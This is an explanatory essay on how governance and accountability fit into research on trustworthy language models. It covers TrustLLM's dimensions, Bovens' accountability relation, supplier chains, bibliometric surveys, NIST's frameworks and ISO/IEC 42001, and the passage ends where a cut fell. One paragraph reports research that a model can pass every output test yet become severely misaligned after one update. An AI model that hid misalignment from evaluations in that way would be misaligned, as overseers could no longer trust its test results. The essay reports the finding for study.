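# Governance of Large Language Models in Trustworthiness Research

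## What trustworthiness, governance and accountability mean for a language model

The governance of large language models (LLMs) consists of the rules, roles, procedures and sanctions that direct how organisations build, release and use them. It has developed alongside technical research on trustworthiness, in which computer scientists test whether a model's outputs are accurate, fair and safe. The two fields use many of the same words, but not always with the same meanings. In some technical papers, "accountability" in particular means a quality of the model, while political scientists and lawyers use it to mean a relation between people or institutions.

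An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each possible next token x<sub>t</sub>, the model computes a probability P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>) from the preceding tokens. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. After training the model to predict tokens, developers adapt it to follow instructions, hold conversations or use tools.

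An LLM has no single task that an inspector can check it against, as a traditional credit-scoring formula does. The same model can draft a credit memo, a lesson plan or a summary of a patient's record, and its developer cannot test every use in advance. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability in LLM applications, notes that an LLM will usually produce fluent text even when it has no evidence to draw on, whereas a database with no matching record returns nothing. Researchers call such an unsupported statement a hallucination. The review cites a mathematical result that a model whose probabilities match its training data must hallucinate at some minimum rate, set by the share of facts that occur only once in that data. The result concerns facts reproduced from training, so it gives no error rate for a model working from documents supplied with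 the question. It does support the review's position that institutions should plan for such errors rather than wait for them to disappear.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example in which ten answers to one clinical question fall, by meaning, into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy of that split, −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), is about 0.80, or 73 per cent of the maximum for three groups, and they treat a spread that wide as evidence of hallucination. Low entropy does not show that the answers are correct, since a model can produce the same wrong answer ten times.

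After release, a provider may change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its safety filters or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede whatever a user types). The organisation using the model may also change the documents it gives the model. The system a regulator inspects one week may therefore differ from the one running the next.

Suppose a bank buys access to an LLM from an outside provider and adds a retrieval system, which finds relevant passages in the bank's files and passes them to the model. The model drafts a credit memo from these passages, and a credit officer uses the memo to decide on a loan. One memo misstates an applicant's income, and the officer refuses the loan. The retrieval system may have fetched the wrong document, or the model may have misreported the right one. An update by the provider may have changed how the model handles tables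 of figures. The officer did not catch the error, and no one can tell from the memo alone where it arose.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something and that trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). They also agree that both depend on the task. For example, the credit officer might reasonably rely on the model to summarise an employer's letter but not to copy an income figure.

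*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers a stricter definition. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", or stated behaviour, if it can maintain that behaviour. A person's trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and the test is whether the trust would fall if someone made the model less trustworthy. An officer who would keep approving memos at the same pace after the model got worse has unwarranted trust, even if this month's memos happen to be correct.

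*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses Lee and See's idea of calibration to describe the two ways trust can fail to match trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness leads to over-reliance, as when the officer accepts the income figure without opening the payslip. Trust that falls short of it leads to under-reliance, as when the officer wastes time redoing sound work. Raising users' trust is therefore not an improvement in itself.

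Researchers agree much less on what makes an LLM trustworthy. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, collected 2,006 publications and closely read the 68 whose abstracts mentioned trust. They found 18 definitions, many of which borrowed from a theory of trust within organisations that bases trust on the trusted party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies easily enough to software, but benevolence does not, and one paper in their sample warned that the borrowing treats a technical product as if it were a person.

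### The eight dimensions in TrustLLM

*Position: TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely used list of eight dimensions of a trustworthy LLM, based on a review of about 500 papers. The last column below is an interpretation of the paper's definitions.

| Dimension | Meaning in TrustLLM | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accurate representation of information, facts and results | The model |
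| Safety | Avoiding unsafe or illegal outputs and keeping conversation healthy | The model |
| Fairness | Design, training and deployment that do not lead to discriminatory outcomes | Both |
| Robustness | Stable performance under varied inputs, such as typing errors or unfamiliar material | The model |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity, and their data | Both |
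| Machine ethics | Moral judgements, conduct in moral situations, and awareness of abilities and of human emotions | The model |
| Transparency | How much information about the model and its outputs is available to the people using it | Mainly the organisation |
| Accountability | The model's own provision of explanations and justifications for its behaviour | The organisation, despite the wording |

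Fairness and privacy depend partly on the model and partly on how people use it, so a model's test score covers only part of the definition. A model might pass every test for stereotypes, but a bank could still use it unfairly by applying it only to applicants from poorer districts. Transparency is partly a technical problem, since nobody can yet read the reason for an output directly from an LLM's weights, but the provider decides whether to disclose its training data and test results. Huang and colleagues built benchmarks for six of the dimensions but not for transparency or accountability.

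Their definition of accountability is the odd one. It requires LLMs to explain and justify themselves "autonomously", and treats accountability as a virtue that a model could have as a person or organisation does. The virtue sense comes from *Two Concepts of Accountability*, in which Bovens (2010), a scholar of public administration, separated two uses of the word. Accountability as a virtue is a praiseworthy readiness to act openly and fairly, while accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account afterwards. Applying the virtue to a model leaves out the mechanism. A model can generate a paragraph defending the wrong income figure, but it has no licence that a regulator could withdraw and no money to compensate the applicant.

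In their appendix, Huang and colleagues discuss four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described for computer systems in 1996: the many people who contribute to a product, the inevitability of bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own a product while disclaiming liability for it. All four concern people and firms. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups accountability with governance, separately from truthfulness and robustness, which seems sounder.

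### Accountability as a relation

Most of the governance literature builds on the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it has done to the forum. The forum may question and judge that account, and the actor may be penalised or rewarded as a result. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

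Suppose a financial regulator investigates the refused loan. The bank is the actor and the regulator is the forum. The bank must first tell the regulator what it did and produce the memo, the documents behind it and its reasons for letting officers work from such drafts. It must do this under a formal or informal obligation, so a voluntary press release would not count. The regulator can then ask questions, such as why nobody compared the figure with the payslip. Finally, the regulator passes judgement, and the bank may face consequences, such as a fine or an order to reconsider the application.

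Scholars have disputed whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens keeps this requirement because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. The forum does not have to impose consequences, or even have the power to impose them itself. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but often secures redress, and Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include such bodies.

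A judgement also needs standards. Chaturvedi and colleagues list them as a separate element, alongside the actor, the forum, the process of explanation and the consequences, though Bovens does not. Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, also includes "formulating and applying normative standards" in the relation. Such standards are difficult to set for LLMs in practice. A regulator can readily say that a memo should state income correctly, but it is harder to say how many wrong memos in a thousand a careful bank may tolerate, or how long an officer should spend checking each one. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared measures for oversight or redress.

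Accountability is narrower than governance. Bovens distinguishes it from control, which includes orders, incentives and laws that direct conduct in advance. A bank rule that officers must check every income figure against a payslip is governance from the day it takes effect. Accountability begins when someone has to answer for ignoring the rule or for never writing it, though the prospect of having to answer can change behaviour beforehand.

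Transparency and explainability are often treated as accountability, but each supplies only part of it. Transparency makes information available. A provider may publish a full account of its model's training and tests, and Bovens regards such openness as an important precondition for accountability, but no particular forum has to read the account, ask about it or act on it. Explainability concerns how an output came about. A good explanation might trace the wrong income to an out-of-date tax return in the bank's files, yet leave open whether the bank should have relied on the memo and who must put things right.

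Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of harm. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof", a criticism that fits a quiet settlement better than a contested lawsuit. In a settlement, the applicant receives money, the bank admits nothing, and nobody establishes how the figure went wrong or whether other memos contain the same error. The phrase is too strong for a contested lawsuit because a court hears evidence, questions the parties and gives judgment, and Bovens counts courts among his forums.

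### The chain of actors

So far we have discussed only the bank, but in practice several organisations and people contribute to an LLM's output. In the bank case, each has a partial view.

| Actor | In the bank case | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company selling access to the LLM | Training data, weights, its own test results | Weights, safety filters, its own system prompt |
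| Integrator | The bank's technical staff | Retrieval system, the bank's prompts, application logs | Retrieval, the bank's prompts, checks on outputs |
| Deployer | The bank as an institution | Its policies, review records and complaints | Who uses the system, for what, and with which checks |
| Reviewer | The credit officer | The memo, and the source documents if the officer opens them | The decision on this loan |
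| Regulator | The financial supervisor | What firms report and what the law lets it demand | Firms' conduct, through orders and penalties |
| Affected person | The applicant | The refusal and whatever reasons the bank gives | Nothing in the system; the applicant can only contest the result |

In this example, the bank is both integrator and deployer. In other cases, a software company might build the retrieval system and sell it to the bank, which would then see even less of how the system works. Such supply chains can be long, as they are for AI hiring tools. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) counts more than 250 commercial hiring products, and data vendors, model developers, platforms and employers each hold part of the responsibility for them.

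System prompts are a small example of what the actors cannot see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions and typically sees no one else's, although the instructions together shape one output. If the provider had told the model to keep all summaries brief, the bank might never learn that this instruction had made the model omit the line separating salary from a one-off bonus. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms probably keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when the firms' components interact, in which case no single firm has anything to disclose.

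Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens described it within public bodies, where so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. He set out four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold the organisation to account, or its most senior official, or any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but it is also the most demanding because the forum must reconstruct who did what.

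Different companies contribute to a decision made with an LLM. Treating the bank as a single actor lets the applicant hold it accountable without working out which component failed, but leaves the provider out of the accountability relationship. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing what the user of the system owes. A provider that knew its model misread scanned payslips would then bear some of the responsibility, but the provider holds most of the evidence of what it knew.

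Chaturvedi and colleagues place the weakest point of the chain between the deployer and the provider. A bank can order its credit officers to check figures and its technical staff to repair the search system, but it cannot order the provider to retrain the model. It typically cannot compel the provider to give notice of an update either, unless the contract requires it. The bank must rely on its choice of supplier, the terms it can negotiate, and any legal duties on providers, such as those the EU AI Act now imposes. The applicant has no contract with the provider and may not know that a language model drafted the memo.

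## How governance entered research on trustworthy language models

The chain of actors behind an LLM's output gives researchers a reason to study institutions as well as models. Several teams have counted papers in ways that help to show whether they have begun to. Bibliometric studies use a publication database to count papers and trace their keywords and citations, while mapping studies sort each paper into categories. (Counts of laws, standards and guidelines are a separate exercise.)

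The counts show fast growth in research on trust and ethics and a marked rise in papers on human oversight. They give much less evidence that technical researchers study governance as a topic in its own right. No team set out to measure governance within the trustworthiness literature, so each count is only an indirect test of the claim.

### Papers on trust and ethics

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues searched the Web of Science Core Collection, a database of peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings, on 21 February 2025. They looked for English-language publications from 2019 onwards that combined a term for the technology ("large language model", "LLM", "generative AI" or "genAI") with any word beginning with "trust" or "ethic". The search covered titles, abstracts, authors' keywords and keywords that the database generates from the titles of cited works. The resulting 2,006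 publications came from 1,160 journals and conferences.

Annual output rose from 3 publications in 2019 to 1,434 in 2024, with only 356 in the four years between. Another 213 had appeared in 2025 by the date of the search. The team projects 1,278 for the whole year, a fall from 2024, but multiplies 213 by six as if two full months had passed. Scaling by days gives about 1,500, so output may still be growing, but more slowly.

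We can infer little about governance from this rise. The search terms did not include "governance", "accountability", "audit" or "regulation", so a paper on auditing LLMs entered the sample only if it also mentioned trust or ethics. A paper on chatbots in tourism could enter it with a passing reference to ethical concerns. Only 68 of the 2,006 abstracts contained a word beginning with "trust", so most of the sample must have matched on "ethic" or through titles and keywords. The team also gives no figure for LLM research as a whole, which also grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the share of LLM papers concerned with trust or ethics may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

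Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues mapped how the main research themes changed over time. In 2019–2022 the themes were general ones, such as artificial intelligence, ethics and machine learning. "Responsible AI" and "AI ethics" appeared in 2023–2024, alongside LLMs and generative AI. In 2025 the themes branched into trustworthiness, disinformation, chatbots, creativity, blockchain and AI in education. On the map, "trustworthiness" develops from "responsible AI", which the team interprets as a rebranding of older principles for LLMs. This is plausible, since an EU expert group's 2019 guidelines already listed transparency, privacy, fairness, robustness and accountability, all of which reappear in TrustLLM. However, the 2025 part of the map is based on only 213 papers.

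The team does not name governance as a theme for any period. Accountability is also missing from the ten most frequent terms in the 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness. Transparency leads that list with 12 mentions, ahead of explainability and reliability with 9 each.

The team also collected 20 strategies for making LLMs more trustworthy. Six papers propose fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. Four propose retrieval-augmented generation, the technique that passes the bank's files to its model. One of the 20 strategies, auditing models after release, comes from a single paper. The team assigns 16 strategies to developers. Users carry out or share the other four, which include reviewing outputs and writing better prompts.

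Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues regard this split as an imbalance in responsibility, but it results partly from their coding, which allows only two actors, the developer and the user. In the bank case, the provider that trained the model and the bank staff who built the retrieval system would both count as developers. The bank's management, the regulator and an outside auditor would fit neither category. The team assigns even post-release audits to the developer, although a developer cannot audit its own model independently.

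Governance becomes prominent only in the team's conclusions, which call for binding law and for frameworks that combine technical measures, such as retrieval, with audits and human review. These recommendations address what the literature lacks and are not evidence that it has taken up governance as a theme.

### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing is the adoption of ethical language without a real commitment to binding rules. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues draw on Green's argument that vague principles and a focus on individuals help companies calm public concern and resist legislation. They think LLM trustworthiness research adds to the problem because excitement about LLMs has drawn in researchers who are unfamiliar with AI ethics and keep proposing new taxonomies. These taxonomies are not binding and give developers little practical guidance.

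The provider in the bank case could advertise its model as trustworthy because it scores well for truthfulness and robustness. That claim may be correct under one taxonomy, but it would not oblige the provider to do anything when the model misreads a payslip. With many taxonomies available, the provider could also pick one that its product already satisfies.

The evidence for the charge is mixed. The team cites Google's withdrawal of its principles on AI weapons and mass surveillance, which does show that a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The 18 competing definitions are weaker evidence. They create an opportunity for ethics washing, but the team did not examine any company's marketing or lobbying, and one would expect inconsistent terms in a field that grew this fast. The charge also covers both researchers who publish redundant taxonomies and companies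 that use them to fend off regulation, although these are quite different activities.

The team wants legislation that goes further than the EU AI Act, which they describe as only proposing risk levels and linking to non-binding guidelines. But the Act also imposes enforceable duties on high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and providing for human oversight. Another research team used those duties to sort the literature.

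### Papers sorted by the requirements of the EU AI Act

That team published its mapping study in 2025. In June 2024 it searched four databases (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Scopus and Web of Science) for papers from 2019 onwards that combined terms for LLMs with terms for trustworthiness. The search returned 12,277 results, or 7,615 after the team removed duplicates. Screening, mostly by title, abstract and keywords, reduced these to 2,735. The team then labelled each study with one or more of seven aspects taken from the Act, or with a general label if none applied.

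| Aspect | Studies | Share of all labels | Share of the 2,735 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,496 | 29.4% | 55% |
| Transparency | 927 | 18.2% | 34% |
| Data and data governance | 809 | 15.9% | 30% |
| Human oversight | 723 | 14.2% | 26% |
| Robustness | 597 | 11.7% | 22% |
| Trustworthiness in general | 403 | 7.9% | 15% |
| Cybersecurity | 74 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Record-keeping | 60 | 1.2% | 2% |

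The team's percentages are shares of the 5,089 labels it assigned. Because a study can have several labels, the last column shows the percentage of studies with each label. Human oversight accounts for about a seventh of the labels but appears in about a quarter of the studies.

Record-keeping, which means logging events so that someone can later trace what a system did, looks badly neglected. The low count may partly reflect the search, because the team left out the term "record-keeping" and relied on "traceability" to find such papers. The search could have missed papers on logs or audit trails that used none of its terms.

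The team also left "accuracy" out of its search terms to keep the number of results manageable, and accuracy still came first by a wide margin. Researchers report accuracy when they test a model for almost any purpose, so other search terms will pick up their papers. The search was more likely to miss papers on record-keeping, because someone writing about log formats has less reason to mention robustness or transparency. The true figure for record-keeping is therefore probably higher than 2 per cent, though it would have to be about twelve times higher to match human oversight.

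The count of 809 studies on data governance may be too high. The team searched for the topic under ethics and bias, so the count probably includes many studies of biased training data that do not address who controls the data or who is accountable for its use.

Of these counts, those for human oversight are the best evidence that a governance topic is growing within LLM research. The number of studies on oversight rose from 52 in 2022 to 334 in the first half of 2024. The mapped literature also grew, from 327 studies to 960, but oversight's share of it rose from about 16 to 35 per cent, while accuracy's share fell from 67 to 44 per cent.

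It is less clear what the oversight papers contain. Healthcare accounted for about 8 per cent of application labels in 2022 and 23 per cent in 2024. Medical researchers often end by recommending that a clinician check the model's output, and one such sentence in an abstract might be enough to earn the oversight label, even if the paper did not study how clinicians check outputs or how many errors they catch. To test the team's consistency, a second researcher re-examined 260 papers and reached the same result for 241 of them, or 93 per cent. But the reported disagreements concern whether a paper belonged in the study, so the test does not show how reliable the oversight labels are.

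### Why TrustLLM tests six of its eight dimensions

The mapping team had a category for record-keeping because the AI Act requires it. Researchers who take their categories from benchmarks are less likely to have one. TrustLLM, for example, has no tests for transparency or accountability, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of benchmarking them. They add that the appropriate amount of transparency depends on the situation, and that an evaluation should also consider why people want the information. They discuss accountability too, but don't propose a test for it.

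A benchmark needs a fixed set of items, an output from the model for each item, and a rule for scoring the outputs. In one of TrustLLM's fairness tests, for example, the model predicts salary levels from 810 records of people's age, education, sex, race and other attributes. The researchers then calculate a p-value, which is the probability of finding differences between groups at least as large as those observed if group membership had no bearing on the predictions. They treat a higher value as better. The measure has weaknesses, such as its dependence on the number of records as well as the size of the difference, but researchers can compute it from the model's outputs alone.

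Accountability does not fit the benchmark format. Two banks could use the same model, where one logs every memo, answers the regulator's questions and compensates applicants for errors, while the other keeps no logs and ignores complaints. A benchmark of the model must give both banks the same score. A test of whether the model justifies its own answers would also miss the difference.

Transparency is a less clear-cut case, since one could score providers on what they disclose. But this would rank companies and research groups rather than models, and the 16 models that TrustLLM compares come from only 11 providers.

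Leaving out the two dimensions was reasonable for a benchmark, but later researchers have built on the shorter list. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) assesses LLMs on the same six dimensions. *TrustLDM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that do not generate text one token after another, describes TrustLLM as an evaluation "across six dimensions". This describes the tests correctly, and neither project needed to measure governance. But the six dimensions work less well for classifying research papers, because a study of audits or complaints does not clearly fit any of them.

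### Six years of the TrustNLP workshop

In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used such a classification to review all 144 papers published from 2021 to 2026 at TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy natural language processing. The proceedings grew from 8 papers to 41 over that time.

The team started from the six dimensions that TrustLLM tested, merged safety with machine ethics, and refined the boundaries using another benchmark, DecodingTrust. They then added explainability, which neither benchmark tested, because it dominated the workshop's first two years. They did not add accountability. Truthfulness was the largest category, with 38 papers, followed by fairness (30), explainability (29), robustness (27), machine ethics and safety (20) and privacy (9). Some papers count in more than one category.

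Any paper on responsibility had to go into one of these categories or remain unlabelled. One team member labelled each paper from its title and abstract, two LLMs did the same independently, and the team member then settled the disagreements. "The Cycle of Trust and Responsibility in Outsourced AI", from 2022, went under machine ethics and safety, although one of the LLMs had given it no label. "Accountable Error Characterization", from 2021, went under explainability. The totals alone don't show that either paper concerned responsibility or accountability.

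Machine ethics and safety was also the category on which the labellers agreed least. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before resolving the disagreements, the human had a kappa of 0.53 with one LLM and 0.51 with the other for machine ethics and safety, compared with 0.88 with both for privacy.

Judging by their titles, very few of the workshop's papers concern institutions, so a governance category would probably have been small. The workshop is also an unlikely place to find governance research, because its organisers deliberately keep its scope narrow and do not treat it as a general venue for AI ethics.

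Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the workshop was typical of its field. They collected 2,169 papers from four major language-processing conferences, choosing those whose titles contained at least one of 30 keywords, such as "bias", "jailbreak", "privacy" or "hallucination". An LLM then sorted the papers into the same six categories, and the proportions were similar to the workshop's. This is decent evidence of the relative weight of the six topics, but it doesn't show that governance is rare at these conferences, because no category covered governance and none of the keywords the team names refers to an institution or a legal duty.

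The word "control" in the review's title also has a technical meaning, which is engineers' ability to constrain a model, for instance by altering its internal activations. Gupta and colleagues discuss a 2026 paper by Bakman and colleagues, which proves that a model can pass every test of its outputs and still become severely misaligned after one apparently harmless training update. Gupta and colleagues take such findings as a reason to examine the inside of models as well as their outputs. Someone interested in governance might add that the provider should have to tell the bank about the update. The two proposals are compatible, but the review develops only the technical one.

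### Growth beside the technical field

Much of the work on governance appears outside computer science. The two most cited papers in the sample that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected have 1,135 citations each. One, by Dwivedi and colleagues in the *International Journal of Information Management*, proposes AI governance as a direction for future research. The other is about education.

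The 18 definitions follow a similar pattern. The one that most clearly puts governance ahead of technical solutions comes from Ganapati and Desouza's paper at a 2024 conference on digital government. They argue that public supervision and regulation help make AI trustworthy. Another comes from an insurance paper in the journal *Technology in Society* that raises the question of whether regulators should actively promote trust in AI. Both papers are in the sample because they discuss trust and LLMs, but neither is about measuring or improving a model.

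A bibliometric study organised around the EU AI Act started from AI governance rather than from trust and ethics. Its researchers also used Web of Science and found that governance was still a small part of AI research, though interest was growing across disciplines and multidisciplinary journals were making notable contributions. Education, healthcare and the management of workers were the most prominent areas of application, and "education", "ethics" and "ChatGPT" were central keywords. These keywords are also prominent in the sample on trust and ethics. The two literatures seem to share many concerns, and perhaps many papers.

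Governance research seems to be growing mainly outside technical work on trustworthiness, in fields such as information systems and public administration. Human oversight is the clearest exception, subject to the reservation about medical abstracts. There is also a body of work on accountability in LLM applications, of which Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies. The separation between governance and technical research may explain why technical papers can end by calling for audits and binding law without specifying who should audit whom or what the law should require.

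The evidence is most limited for legal scholarship. None of these teams reports searching a specialist legal database, and the team that sorted papers by the AI Act chose its databases for their relevance to engineering and computer science. Researchers could directly test the judgement that governance is growing mainly outside the technical field. They would search LLM papers for "governance", "accountability", "audit" and "liability", then compare the yearly share of papers using these terms in computing with the share in law and management. If the share were rising as fast in computing as in the other fields, that judgement would have to change.

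## What governance frameworks cover

A governance framework is a document that sets out what organisations should or must do about the risks of AI. It should supply the details that technical papers leave out when they call for audits and human review, such as who does the reviewing and what they must record. The best-known frameworks are voluntary, although a contract, a regulator or a statute may give some of their contents legal force.

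There are many governance frameworks, and they are hard to compare. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes frameworks for reducing AI risk as fragmented, inconsistent in their terms and incomplete in their coverage. "Monitoring", for example, could mean tracking a model's error rate or checking that staff follow a procedure. The bank whose LLM misstated an applicant's income is a useful test case, because we can ask what each framework would have had the bank do differently.

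### NIST's framework and its four functions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops standards and guidance but does not regulate AI companies. Its *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is voluntary. The first part describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which overlap heavily with TrustLLM's eight dimensions. The second part divides organisations' work on AI risk into four functions.

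**Govern** covers the whole organisation, including its policies, roles, risk tolerance and dealings with suppliers. For example, a bank would decide who may approve an LLM for credit work and who may switch it off.

**Map** means working out the setting in which a particular system will run. The bank would record that the model drafts memos for credit officers, that it reads scanned payslips, and that a wrong income figure could lead the bank to deny an applicant a loan.

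**Measure** means testing for the risks identified under Map and tracking them over time. The bank would count how often the memos misstate income and check whether errors are more common for some groups of applicants.

**Manage** means deciding what to do about each risk. The bank could reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it, and would also plan for incidents.

NIST applies the Govern function to all stages of an organisation's risk management, while staff can carry out the other three, Map, Measure and Manage, for a particular system. Staff repeat this work as the system or its use changes. For example, if the provider updates a model that a bank uses, the bank has to measure again, and if loan officers start using the model to draft refusal letters, the bank has to map that new use.

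### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, is a companion to the NIST framework with the same main title. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
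| Confabulation | Confident but false output, also known as hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the resources used in training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform outputs |
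| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unjustified aversion to it or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Easier spread of false or unreliable content, including deliberate disinformation |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Easier production of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images without consent |
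| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted or can trace |

A single error can involve several of these risks. If the model misreported the payslip, the wrong income figure was a confabulation. The officer who did not check the figure over-relied on the system, which is a human-AI configuration problem. The bank could not tell whether its own retrieval system or the provider's update caused the error, which is a value chain problem.

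The Profile contains 212 suggested actions, each listed under a subcategory of one of the four functions and tagged with the risks it addresses. Eighteen are tagged for confabulation. One of these, MS-2.5-003, is to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before deployment and during use. It belongs to a subcategory of Measure under which an organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable. Another of the eighteen, GV-1.3-002, is to set minimum performance thresholds and use them in deciding whether to deploy.

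The bank could combine these two actions by having staff run the model on old loan files and compare the income in each memo with the payslip. It would then approve the model only if the error rate is below a limit set in advance. Suppose the limit is one wrong figure per hundred memos. If staff check 300 memos and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the limit, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate would produce 300 clean memos only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). Thirty clean memos would be weak evidence, since the same model would produce them 74 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the old files resemble future ones. NIST suggests setting a limit but leaves its level and the sample size to the bank.

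The tags can miss actions that are relevant to a risk. Of the 18 actions tagged for confabulation, ten come under Measure and none under Map. One action under Map is to use fact-checking techniques on generated information, but it is tagged only for information integrity, so bank staff who filtered the list by confabulation would miss it.

The Profile is surprisingly helpful on the relationship between deployer and provider, where the bank has least control. It suggests contract terms that let an organisation evaluate a supplier's processes, assign liability for incidents and for changes to the system, and secure notice of serious incidents. With such terms, the bank might have learned that an update had changed how the model handled tables, but a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get them. NIST has not settled the division of responsibility either. Its *Workshop on SI Incident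 Management* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

The Profile gives the rejected applicant much less. One subcategory of Measure calls for processes through which affected people can report problems and appeal outcomes. The five actions under it concern impact assessments, studies of how users perceive AI content, tests for bias, training materials and collecting feedback, but none explains how to run an appeal. Elsewhere, NIST suggests setting aside time and resources for "recourse processes", but does not specify who should hear a complaint, how quickly, or what they could order.

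### The revision of NIST's framework

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the 2023 framework, according to NIST's website. The instruction did not apply to the Profile, but the Profile's risks of information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias overlap with much of what it targeted. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which some US agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's illustration of the new framework retains the four functions.

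Another US document is closer to the bank's situation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of SI, including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). The framework's 16 components include human controls, vendor risk, testing, documentation and internal audit. A bank also has good reason to read it, since an examiner who finds a weakness can press the bank to correct it. None of the 16 headings refers to customers' complaints, though the one on compliance could include them.

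### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate means

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs some part of its work, checks the results and corrects what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as the standards many companies already use for quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

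An organisation that adopts the standard first defines which activities, sites and AI systems are in scope. Senior managers set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks, including the effects on individuals and society, and choose measures to deal with them. The organisation must carry out internal audits, have its managers review the results, and correct any failures to follow its own rules or the standard's, after which the cycle repeats.

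Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups:

- policies on AI
- internal roles, and a way for staff to report concerns
- resources, such as data, tools, computing power and people with the right skills
- assessment of impacts on individuals, groups and society
- the life cycle of an AI system, including testing, technical documentation, monitoring and event logs
- the quality, origin and preparation of data
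- information for users and others, including plans for communicating incidents and a way for outsiders to report adverse effects
- responsible and intended use
- the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers

An organisation does not have to adopt every control in Annex A. It compares its own measures with the annex and records in a statement of applicability which controls it has adopted, which it has left out and why. The controls are also general. For example, an organisation must decide at which stages of the system's life cycle to keep event logs, and must keep them at least while the system is in use, but the standard does not prescribe what a log of a credit memo should contain.

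ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. An organisation hires a certification body, whose auditors examine documents, interview staff and check samples of records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It certifies that the organisation's management system meets the standard's requirements within the stated scope.

Certification applies to the organisation, not the model. The auditors do not establish that an LLM is accurate or fair, that a particular memo was correct, or that the organisation complies with the law. A certified bank could still send out memos with wrong income figures, but it should have a process for noticing the errors and finding their cause. An auditor who found that staff ignored this process could report a nonconformity.

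Scope matters just as much when the certificate belongs to a supplier. If the provider's certificate covers model development, it does not cover the bank's retrieval system or how credit officers use the memos, and it might not cover the product the bank has bought. The bank would learn more from the scope and the statement of applicability than from the certificate itself.

### Singapore's framework for agents

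NIST and ISO wrote these documents before AI agents were in wide use. An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, for example by searching files, sending emails or changing entries in a database. The Generative AI Profile mentions autonomous agents in a list of security threats but does not discuss them separately.

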